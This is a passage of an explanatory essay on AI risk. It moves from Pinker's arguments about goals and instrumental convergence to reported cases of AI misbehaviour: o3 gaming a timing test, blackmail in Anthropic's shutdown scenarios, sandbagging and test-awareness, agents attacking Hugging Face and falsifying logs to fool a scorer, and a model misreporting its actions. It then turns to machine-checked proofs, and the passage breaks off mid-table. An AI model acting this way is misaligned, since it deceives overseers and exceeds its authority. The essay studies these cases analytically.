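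Pinker agrees here with the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom also warns against expecting machines to have human passions, and both men think a highly intelligent machine could have peaceful goals. They disagree about instrumental convergence. Pinker's argument shows that a machine need not enjoy power or want it for its own sake. But Omohundro's robot resists its owner only because it cannot play chess while switched off, a reason that does not depend on evolution.

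Pinker could answer that no sensible engineer would build a machine that cared only about chess. A machine with limits on its time and budget and a strong preference for obeying its owner would have reasons not to seek power. This answer is good for many jobs but weaker for running a business or a long research project, because such work has no obvious end point, and extra money and computing power nearly always help. The danger therefore depends on what jobs people give machines and how reliably they can make the machines care about the limits.

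### Would a clever machine misread its instructions?

Pinker's second argument is about machines that take their instructions too literally. In one of his examples, a machine told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. Pinker calls such stories self-refuting because they require designers brilliant enough to build a superintelligent machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and a machine clever enough to rewire people's brains but unable to understand a simple request. He considers balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means to be part of intelligence. Müller and Cannon note that the AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy has called a similar puzzle the "singularity paradox".

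The argument works well for a machine that is trying to do what people mean, since greater intelligence should make its mistakes rarer. But a machine can understand an intention without being motivated to follow it. A tax lawyer may know what legislators meant by a law and still help a client exploit its wording. Similarly, a superintelligent machine could know that its designers would object to its plan and treat their objection as a problem to get around.

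How far this reply succeeds depends on how people give the machine its goals.

| Source of the machine's goals | Effect of understanding people better |
|---|---|
| Programmers wrote a formula for it to maximize | It still pursues the formula, including any mistakes |
| Engineers copied a human brain | It pursues that person's goals more effectively, good or bad |
| Designers succeeded in making it care about what people mean | It follows their intentions more closely, as Pinker expects |
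| Trainers rewarded behaviour they liked | It depends on which goal the training produced |

The reply is strongest when programmers write a formula, because nothing in the formula refers to what they meant. Pinker is right if the machine already cares about people's intentions, but its designers have to give it that concern, and skill with language doesn't guarantee it.

Training makes the answer less certain. Chalmers pointed out that when a machine learns its goals, designers control the learning process but don't directly control the result. If trainers reward helpful answers, a machine that cares about helping and one that cares only about the reward would give the same answers for as long as helpfulness earns the reward. Pinker's hope is more reasonable for today's language models than for a machine with a handwritten formula, because these models learn a great deal about human intentions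 from text before trainers start rewarding them. Finding out whether this gives them the intended goals requires experiments on trained models.

Pinker's point about testing has a similar limit. Bostrom's pi machine would cooperate while it expected cooperation to produce more digits. If it later expected to calculate more digits by destroying humanity, it would stop cooperating at once, even though its goal had not changed. Tests under the earlier conditions would have found nothing wrong. Testing would still catch many simpler faults. A machine could exploit this weakness only if it could tell when the conditions had changed.

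### Do goals survive from one generation to the next?

Even if people gave the first machine exactly the right goals, an intelligence explosion would replace that machine many times. If each generation were 10% more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold gain would take 49 generations. If each generation had a 99% chance of passing on its goals intact, the chance that they survived all 49 would be 61%. At 99.9% per generation it would be 95%, and at 95% it would be about 8%. This simple calculation assumes that the chances are independent and that no generation corrects an earlier error.

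Chalmers gives several reasons why goals might change. In an emergency, a machine might have to build a powerful successor without time to get the successor's values right. Building or improving a machine could also have unforeseen consequences. And if Kant was right, a more intelligent successor might reject its predecessor's values for good reasons.

However, a machine has a reason to protect its final goal, because it is more likely to achieve the goal if its future self or its successor still has it. Bostrom thinks this reason can be even more fundamental than survival, since software can copy itself and may have no preference about which copy continues. He also describes exceptions in which a machine might change its goals to make its promises more credible, or drop part of a complicated goal that took a lot of memory to store and almost never mattered.

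Threats and bribes can also change a machine's goal. Häggström imagines a more powerful machine capturing a paperclip maximizer and ordering it to care about ecosystems instead. The captor threatens to destroy the maximizer and every paperclip it finds if the maximizer refuses, and promises to maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips if it agrees. The maximizer gives up its goal because doing so results in more paperclips.

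*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has, but not to keep those goals. An agent that has dropped a goal makes no mistake by ignoring it, because the requirement covers only the goals it still has. A comment on the LessWrong post of the same name replies that people will probably build AI systems that judge the future by their present preferences, as humans roughly do. Such a system would see losing its goal as a bad result before it happened. Many machines might therefore protect their goals even if rationality does not require it.

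Armstrong suggested to Häggström that a machine's goals might drift towards one of a limited number of stable end points. People would then have less freedom to choose a machine's goals than the orthogonality thesis suggests, but more than if every intelligent machine ended up with the same morality. They would need to find out which end points were good for humans and give the machine initial goals close enough to one of those.

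Some researchers, including Yudkowsky, have proposed designing AI with a mathematical proof that it and all its successors will keep certain benign values. Chalmers considers such a proof an ideal to aim for but thinks it optimistic to expect one for the first superintelligent machines. He also suggests making early machines strongly averse to building successors, so that people can study each generation before deciding whether to create the next. Commercial and military competition would make such delays hard to maintain.

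A machine that wanted to preserve its goals would face the same difficulty as its human designers. A more intelligent successor could help it achieve those goals, but might have different ones. If the machine could not rule this out, it might refuse to build the successor, as Good thought a selfish machine might, and the intelligence explosion would slow or stop.

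## Do today's AI systems acquire the goals they are trained for?

Training gives today's AI systems roughly the goals their developers intend, but it also teaches them habits nobody wanted. They usually work out what people mean and do it. But some have cheated at tasks while admitting that the user would object, and in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents broke into another company's computers to try to pass a test.

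### How training shapes a model's goals

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. This doesn't give the model a single goal of its own, because the text includes writing by honest advisers and swindlers, and a good predictor must be able to continue either.

Developers then train the model on feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In some versions, another AI system compares the answers using written principles. Developers want honest and helpful answers, but this process rewards whatever the judge likes, which can include flattery, and it can also reward something irrelevant. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a reward model at OpenAI that gave higher scores to answers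 mentioning goblins and similar creatures. The language model learned to mention them, OpenAI used its answers to train newer models, and the habit spread.

Developers also reward models for completing tasks that a computer can check. If a model writes a program that passes a set of tests, training strengthens whatever the model did to pass them. The developers want a program that works, but a model that tampers with the tests gets the same reward. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to measure. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by rewarding it for points. The program scored more by circling and repeatedly hitting the same targets than by finishing the race.

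A model can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is right. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to collect a coin in a video game. During training the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. Collecting the coin and running to the right had earned the same reward, so nothing in the training favoured the intended goal. The program needed more varied training, not the better measure that would have fixed the boat race.

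### Cheating that the model recognizes

Ignorance could explain the boat program's behaviour, since it knew nothing about races, but it doesn't explain the cases in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to write a program that did a calculation quickly. The model's program found the answer the scoring system had already worked out, and interfered with the timing so that it seemed to take almost no time. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

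How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. It cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large collection of tasks and in about 30% of runs on a second. On one task, it cheated every time. METR suggests that o3 could see the whole scoring program in the second collection, which made cheating easier and more tempting, though those tasks may also have been harder.

Changing the instructions made little difference to how often o3 cheated. METR tried several versions on one task, with 20 runs for each. According to MIRI, o3 planned to cheat in 16 runs (80%) with the original wording and in 19 (95%) when METR asked it to use only methods the designer had probably intended, a difference that could easily be chance. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 runs, although METR thought the model could probably tell that the story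 was contrived.

METR also pays people for good scores on its tasks, and it knew of only one person who had cheated in this way. But people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

o3 received no reward for its scores in METR's tests, so METR thinks that cheating had earned rewards in training and that the habit carried over to similar tasks. The ten answers are incomplete evidence that o3 knew it was cheating. On some other tasks it consistently said that its cheating was what the user wanted, and it may have treated some tests as games in which unusual solutions were allowed. But on the calculation task it could plainly identify what the user intended and still did something else.

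METR warns that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating also rewards cheating that the monitor misses. It cites experiments in which such training made models cheat more subtly, and suggests instead fixing the flaw in the scoring program that the cheating exploits.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training on one narrow task can change how a model behaves on many others. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is hard to explain if a model learns only the behaviour in its training examples.

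In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) examined why the effect is broad but uneven. They tried different training schedules to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. They also compared each model's internal activity before and after training. The changes on the training questions overlapped considerably with the changes on unrelated questions, so the model seemed to be learning much the same thing for both. Its activity before the narrow training also helped predict how well it would behave on each question afterwards. What a model learns from new examples depends partly on what it has already learned, so developers cannot predict the result from the examples alone.

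Learning to reward hack can lead to other bad behaviour in a similar way. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat at programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to deceive people and sabotage AI safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but showed much less of the other bad behaviour. One plausible explanation is that rewarding a model for breaking rules makes it more inclined to break rules in general, and that permission reduces this effect because cheating no longer breaks a rule. Because the researchers had taught the model how to cheat, the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

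### When a model's assignment conflicts with its employer's wishes

Anthropic also tested what models do when the goal in their instructions conflicts with what their employer now wants. In June 2025 it placed 16 models from several companies in fictional workplaces. In the best-known test, a model handled a company's email and was told to promote American industry. The emails revealed that the company was changing direction and would soon replace the model, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

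*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces parts of Anthropic's report, which found some willingness to cause harm in models from every major company it tested. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use. It had also designed the scenario so blackmail was nearly the only way for the model to protect its goal, and had put the executive's secret directly in front of it, so the high percentages are a poor guide to how often a model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office. The results do show that the models' training against causing harm could fail when it conflicted with an assignment. They don't show that training had given the models a lasting wish to promote industry, since that goal came from written instructions.

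### Models that can tell they are being tested

A model may behave better when it recognizes a test, which would make it look safer than it is. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 sometimes wrote in its reasoning whether it thought the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs when it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% when it said it was in a test. This doesn't prove that suspecting a test caused the better behaviour, because the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways.

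In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found stronger evidence while trying to reduce covert actions, such as lying about a task or hiding relevant information. In one test, a model read that it would not be released if it did too well on chemistry questions, and deliberately got some wrong. The researchers trained o3 and o4-mini to consider a set of rules against deception before acting, then tested them on 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of runs for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

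This was about a thirtyfold reduction, but the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. When the researchers experimentally varied this awareness, the models took more covert actions the less aware they were, so the researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognizing tests. A few serious failures remained after the training.

Testing can miss rare faults even in a model that never recognizes when it is being tested. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a model doing a million tasks a day would fail about 3,000 times a day. And if the model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use, no number of tests will reveal its failure rate in ordinary use.

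### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

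The test required each agent to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back data as proof. By mistake, an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs could not be broken into that way. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, many of them after failing at an impossible task, and about 700 of these joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

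The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI at first reported that they had wanted to steal the answers, but they had already worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task within hours. They expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained by cheating. The scorer did not read the records, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts, and 66 in obtaining passwords or computing resources. AI systems sorted the agents by motive, and the investigators did not have time to check the results in detail.

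The agents' written reasoning shows that many knew the attack was outside their task. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. One agent refused because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data, and the agent that had suggested the plan dropped it. A search of the records found that three to six agents had considered alerting a human, but none did.

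Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn more about the scorer, which is strange if each agent cared only about its own score. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain this behavior, but Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to investigate the training. If this explanation is right, the agents continued a habit that was useful in training where nobody wanted it, as did the program that ran past the coin.

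The attack is evidence for part of Omohundro's argument, because agents with an ordinary goal sought access and resources to help them achieve it. It doesn't support his prediction about self-preservation, since some agents willingly ended their own runs. The agents also seemed to have little interest in deceiving people. Many tried to falsify the records of their work, and at least 7% of the records contained small falsifications, but their stated aim was to fool the scorer.

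The investigators and some readers disagreed about how alarming this was. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to an AI takeover. She feared that more capable agents could secretly keep running inside an AI company and gradually gain control of it. A commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete a task and hid information because it helped. This explains their motives well but is not very reassuring, because an agent trying that hard at another task might find it useful to deceive people.

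The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI chose the period to examine, could remove confidential information from the report, and had made the main model unavailable for testing. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the records, and it made errors and sometimes described malicious acts too kindly. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the activity leading up to the attack began in May, well before the period the investigators studied. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, argued that an investigation on these terms was not truly independent. One also blamed the test, because an agent facing certain failure has nothing to lose by cheating. The test probably did contribute, but people will sometimes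 give agents impossible tasks in ordinary work too.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic's agents also escaped from test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the attack. It explained in *Path to Astra* that it strengthened its alignment training and controls before restarting a large training run on August 28.

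### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope and telling users what it had done. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model misreported its actions in some tests. It also went beyond its assigned task without asking permission, sometimes by using outside tools or services when this could be unsafe.

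Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was also less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished, which was an improvement users wanted. Jain said it was difficult to train a model to push through obstacles while staying within its limits. A persistent agent that cannot open a file may look for another way in, and whether that is helpful or a breach of security depends on why the file was closed. Training that rewards only finished work would encourage the workaround in both cases.

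OpenAI did not know what had made the model worse. It planned to investigate, and to train later versions from the same base model with rewards for the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The decision to cancel the release shows that tests can find such faults beforehand. But OpenAI's earlier tests had not prevented its agents from taking images that ChatGPT users had provided and posting them on photo-sharing websites. The company found that this had happened more than 50 times.

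### Evidence that alignment is improving

Cases of cheating and hacking attract attention because they are unusual. People often give AI systems vague and incomplete instructions, and the systems usually infer what people mean. Someone who asks for a shorter version of a letter doesn't have to add that the important points should stay. Even o3, which cheated persistently on a few tasks, did so in under 1% of runs on METR's larger collection of tasks.

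eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than the older GPT-5.6 Sol to respect restrictions and stay within its authorized scope. OpenAI called it the company's most aligned model to date. Anthropic reported a low risk from misalignment for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. Both companies were judging their own products, and a low risk can reflect good safeguards or a limited ability to cause harm as well as good goals. Still, GPT-6 Astra's improvement and GPT-6.1 Astra's decline suggest that alignment depends on the details of training and does not consistently improve or worsen as models become more capable.

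AI might also help to solve the problem. In an August 2026 study, automated researchers reduced all ten of the unwanted AI behaviours they worked on. If this works more generally, alignment research could speed up along with the rest of AI research. That would answer one of the main worries about an intelligence explosion, that people would have too little time to correct each new generation of machines.

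It is hard to know whether an automated researcher has succeeded. It can test a faster program by running it, but a model that has stopped lying may give the same test results as one that has learned to lie more convincingly. METR warned in 2025 that reward hacking could therefore hold back automated alignment research more than automated AI research in general. People had already identified the ten behaviours, so success with them is weaker evidence about faults that nobody has noticed.

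### What this means for far more capable machines

None of these experiments tested a superintelligent machine, so we cannot infer from their failure rates how often one would misbehave. Developers may train future systems differently, and a more capable system might understand its limits better. It might also recognize tests more reliably and find ways to cheat that people could not detect. The experiments show that several kinds of failure are possible in systems built by today's methods, and that training against a failure can greatly reduce it without eliminating it.

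Today's systems seem to have a mixture of learned tendencies rather than one fixed goal, such as making paperclips. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to pass a test, help their peers and, in a few cases, respect ethical limits, and the aim that took priority varied from agent to agent. This mixture is a reason to doubt arguments that assume a single final goal, but it also makes behaviour in new situations harder to predict. A further problem is that a habit nobody chose can pass from one generation of models to the next, as in the trivial case of OpenAI's goblins.

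Pinker is mostly right that capable machines will not misunderstand us. Language models have become much better at understanding instructions, and the comic misunderstandings he mocked are now rare. But o3 wrote that its plan went against the user's intention, and agents attacking Hugging Face wrote that they had no authority to do so. These systems did not act on what they understood, and greater intelligence would not necessarily correct that.

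Pinker also expected sensible designers to test such a machine before giving it control, but the Hugging Face attack happened during a test. OpenAI's engineers had set impossible tasks in an environment that failed to keep the agents apart or contain them. Pinker could reasonably reply that these were engineering mistakes that engineers can fix, just as they have made aircraft and cars safer after accidents. That approach works as long as the accidents are small enough to learn from and people can still find out what went wrong.

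## Would humans still understand what the machines do?

People would probably understand many of the results superintelligent machines produced, though often long afterward. "Understanding" covers three abilities that people could lose separately: predicting what a machine will do, following its reasoning, and seeing how it works inside. A patient can follow a surgeon's explanation of an operation but can't predict every cut, and neither of them can see how the surgeon's brain reaches its decisions.

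### Predicting the outcome without the moves

Vinge argued in 1993 that no current model of reality could predict what happens after superhuman intelligence arrives. All our forecasts assume that humans are the cleverest beings involved, and a forecaster would have to think of everything a cleverer mind might think of. ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* illustrates his view by saying that we would know as little about a posthuman civilization as a goldfish knows about ours. Yet Vinge also asked whether people could guide events so as to survive, which makes sense only if some actions would predictably improve their chances.

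Yudkowsky later refined the argument. An amateur who plays chess against Garry Kasparov cannot predict his moves but can be almost certain of losing. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 800 points above an opponent should score about 99% of the available points. As the gap in skill grows, the result becomes easier to predict even though the moves become harder to predict. Similarly, a visitor whose friend drives her to the airport may not know any of the turns but still expects to arrive.

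This kind of prediction requires knowing both an agent's goal and its ability to achieve it. The forecast would fail if Kasparov secretly wanted to lose. Forecasters can also misjudge ability. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador recalls that the mathematician Terence Tao said in October 2026 that the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, was still beyond AI. Tao thought people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. A mathematician working with Claude proved the hypothesis five weeks after Tao's remark.

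Bostrom suggested three ways to predict a superintelligent machine despite these problems. If its designers succeeded in giving it a certain goal, we could expect it to achieve that goal. If they had copied a human mind, the machine might keep that person's motives. And if instrumental convergence holds, we could expect it to seek certain resources whatever its goal. A contributor to *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* wrote that other creatures survive alongside people by predicting the few parts of human behaviour that matter to them. We might learn to predict machines in the same limited way.

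Yudkowsky's argument lets us predict that a machine will achieve its goal, but not what else will happen along the way. A game of chess can end in only three ways, but a machine that set out to halve a country's carbon emissions could do so by inventing a cheap fuel or by closing most of the factories.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

People don't always need to follow a machine's reasoning, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, 8,633 is the product of two primes. Finding them by dividing by 2, 3, 5 and each later prime in turn takes 24 divisions, but confirming the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication. The difference grows quickly with the size of the number. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the product on an ordinary computer.

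Mathematical proofs have the same advantage once someone has written them in a formal language. *The Mathematician at the Wall* explains that a computer can always check whether such a proof is valid, but in any sufficiently rich branch of mathematics no procedure can decide for every statement whether a proof exists. The most widely used system for writing and checking these proofs in recent AI work is Lean, a programming language that Microsoft developed in the early 2010s. Its kernel, a small program, uses a few basic axioms to check that the argument has no gaps. The kernel could contain a bug, so programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that two versions are unlikely to share a mistake.

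Lean can confirm only that a file proves the statement written in it, so a person still has to check that the statement matches the intended problem.

Many useful answers are hard to check. Suppose a machine plans a delivery route through 50 towns. Anyone can add up the distances and confirm that the route is shorter than 2,000 kilometres, but confirming that no shorter route exists may be as hard as finding the best one. Doctors may have to wait 20 years to learn whether a new drug causes harm after that long. If a machine proposes a new tax system, people may not agree on what would count as success.

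Proofs in ordinary language are an intermediate case. OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research problems in February 2026 and admitted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. The problems came from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute questions whose answers they know but have never put online. Experts refereed solutions from four AI systems to the project's second set of ten problems. Tao (2026) reports in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that at least one system produced an acceptable solution to seven of the ten, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. A few days of an expert's time could easily cost more than that, so checking these proofs may already be more expensive than finding them.

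### Could some ideas be beyond us?

David Deutsch, who debated Pinker about general-purpose machines, argues in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* that humans can grasp any explanation. A general-purpose computer can carry out any computation if it has enough memory and time, and so can a person with a pencil and unlimited paper. If understanding an explanation is a kind of computation, people could in principle understand any explanation that a machine could. Machines would differ from us only in speed and memory, and technology might give us more of both.

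The weak step in Deutsch's argument is the move from carrying out a computation to understanding it. The man in Searle's Chinese room can follow every rule without understanding any Chinese. Similarly, a clerk could check a formal proof line by line without knowing why the theorem is true. His argument also requires that people can always turn such a computation into concepts they can think with. The history of science gives this some support, since students now learn in a few weeks ideas that took great scientists years to discover.

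The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that some ideas may be closed to human minds, just as a rat cannot grasp some ideas that a monkey can. Bostrom has discussed a bear that tries to imagine a superbear. The bear would presumably picture a bigger animal that caught more fish, and it would never think of writing or medicine. Our own picture of superintelligence could be just as limited. But being unable to think of an idea is different from being unable to understand it when someone explains it. A bear could neither think of medicine nor follow an explanation of it, whereas people regularly understand things they could not have thought of. Deutsch would say that humans crossed a threshold that bears did not, so we can learn little about our position relative to machines from comparisons with bears and goldfish.

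Limited memory and time are a more serious problem for his view, because some truths have no short proof. Suppose a formula could use the length of any provable statement to calculate a maximum length for its shortest proof. A computer could then settle every question by trying all the proofs up to that length. Since no procedure can settle every question, there is no such formula, and some short statements must have only enormously long proofs. A stronger set of axioms can shorten some of these proofs but creates new statements with the same problem.

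Deutsch could answer that a truth of this kind has no explanation, so nobody is missing one. This is a fair defence of his principle, but in practice a machine with a very large memory might work easily with ideas that a person could not hold in mind at once. If an explanation took 500 years to study, humans could understand it in principle, but nobody would live long enough to do so. Nobody knows how often superintelligent machines would have such ideas, so the best evidence comes from cases in which people have tried to learn from machines that already surpass them.

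### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, became far better at chess than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) investigates whether AlphaZero had learned chess concepts that people did not know, and whether people could learn them.

Researchers searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns corresponding to ways of playing chess. They removed patterns that were already common in human play and those they could not teach to another chess program. For each remaining pattern, they chose positions that illustrated it. Four top grandmasters tried to find the best moves in such positions, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried new positions based on the same patterns. All four did better on the new positions than they had on the first set.

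Schut and colleagues concluded that AlphaZero may contain knowledge that humans don't yet have but could learn. The experiment supports this for the concepts they tested, but it is weaker evidence for Deutsch's claim about every possible explanation, because the researchers deliberately kept the concepts that were easiest to teach. The sample was also only four grandmasters, who may have learned to find better moves without being able to say why they were better. Still, they learned from a machine that gave no explanations, and one that could also answer questions might be a much better teacher.

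### Hundreds of proofs at once

Mathematicians faced a much larger body of machine knowledge on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the model attempted about 4,000 problems. A typical result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open question in theoretical computer science, and a solution to a problem about operator algebras open since the 1940s.

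OpenAI had software check only part of this work. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean. OpenAI acknowledged from the start that results without a Lean version might contain mistakes. The day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts after a sign error was found in a proof, and revised 14 others.

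Independent confirmation has been patchy. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* said that an advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed the results, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the group had not endorsed them. In *After the heroes*, Neal McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the Lean proofs and checking that they were internally consistent, without understanding any of them. His check doesn't establish whether each proof matches its manuscript or whether the result is new.

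People can sometimes catch up quickly. The model had produced a 49-page argument for a weaker version of the Riemann Hypothesis, and within weeks Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had reduced it to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. Mathematicians now have a separate reason to believe the result, because it follows from the full hypothesis, which has since been proved. For most of the results without a Lean version, they still have little to rely on except OpenAI's word and their own reading.

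OpenAI had checked some earlier work more thoroughly. In August it announced ten results on problems that had each been open for at least a decade, and Quartz reported that its Lean files covered every step of all ten. But even a complete check can leave readers confused. In September OpenAI published a paper with a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, along with a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later showed that the two did not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Anyone who read the paper to understand the verified proof would have been studying a different argument.

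A third case involved Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI announced in October that a model had proved the theory mathematically sound, which is the first half of another famous problem. A committee of five physicists accepted the proof on November 10, after confirming that about a million lines of Lean code addressed the right question. They were qualified to judge what the proof established, but they could not explain how it did so. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version.

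### A proof that its author did not understand

In August, Tao warned that there might soon be a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. One appeared on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis is about how far the number of primes can differ from what a simple formula predicts. There are 78,498 primes below one million, while Carl Friedrich Gauss's formula gives about 78,627 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). Riemann linked these errors to the points where a certain function equals zero. If all the important points lie on a single line, as he supposed, the errors are as small as they can be.

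Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code proving the Riemann Hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Dozens of people had processed the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Experts had already examined that version. Several proof checkers accepted it, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that the code also proves a more general version covering a family of related functions.

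Almost nobody could say why the Riemann hypothesis was true. Levent Alpöge chose the general approach, but Claude supplied key steps. Alpöge warned that his summary of those steps might make no sense. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that his work with AI produced more than 250,000 pages, which would take 68 years to read at ten pages a day.

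Mathematicians disagreed sharply about what Alpöge had achieved. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge and wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things", as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand, so the code does not count as one.

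This last dispute is partly about the word "proof". The code gives mathematicians very good reason to believe the hypothesis, which is valuable in itself because much existing work assumes it is true. But they had also hoped that a proof would contain ideas they could use on other problems, and they have to understand it to find those ideas. Whether they call the code a proof changes neither how certain the hypothesis is nor what ideas they can get from it.

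### How people are catching up

People began to understand the proof within days. Datta reports that one team reduced the code to about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5 per cent of the original. A group at the University of Zagreb used its own AI system to turn the proof into a more clearly structured article in ordinary mathematical language, according to srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*. On December 2, Holtz (2026) published a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* that built on one mathematician's simplification and another's explanation. It was incomplete because Holtz did not derive one of the estimates it needs.

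In interviews recorded before the Riemann proof appeared, the mathematician Daniel Litt said people might not understand a machine's proof either because it was badly explained or because it was too complicated for anyone to get through in a lifetime. The Riemann proof looked like the second kind at first, but it was quickly shortened, which suggests that much of the difficulty was bad explanation. Alpöge said the code was full of garbage and expected most of the argument to prove unnecessary. Some truths have only enormously long proofs, so Litt's second kind must exist, though nobody knows how many of those truths matter to anyone.

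The table shows how far checking and understanding had come by early December 2026.

| Result | Machine check | Human understanding |
|---|---|---|
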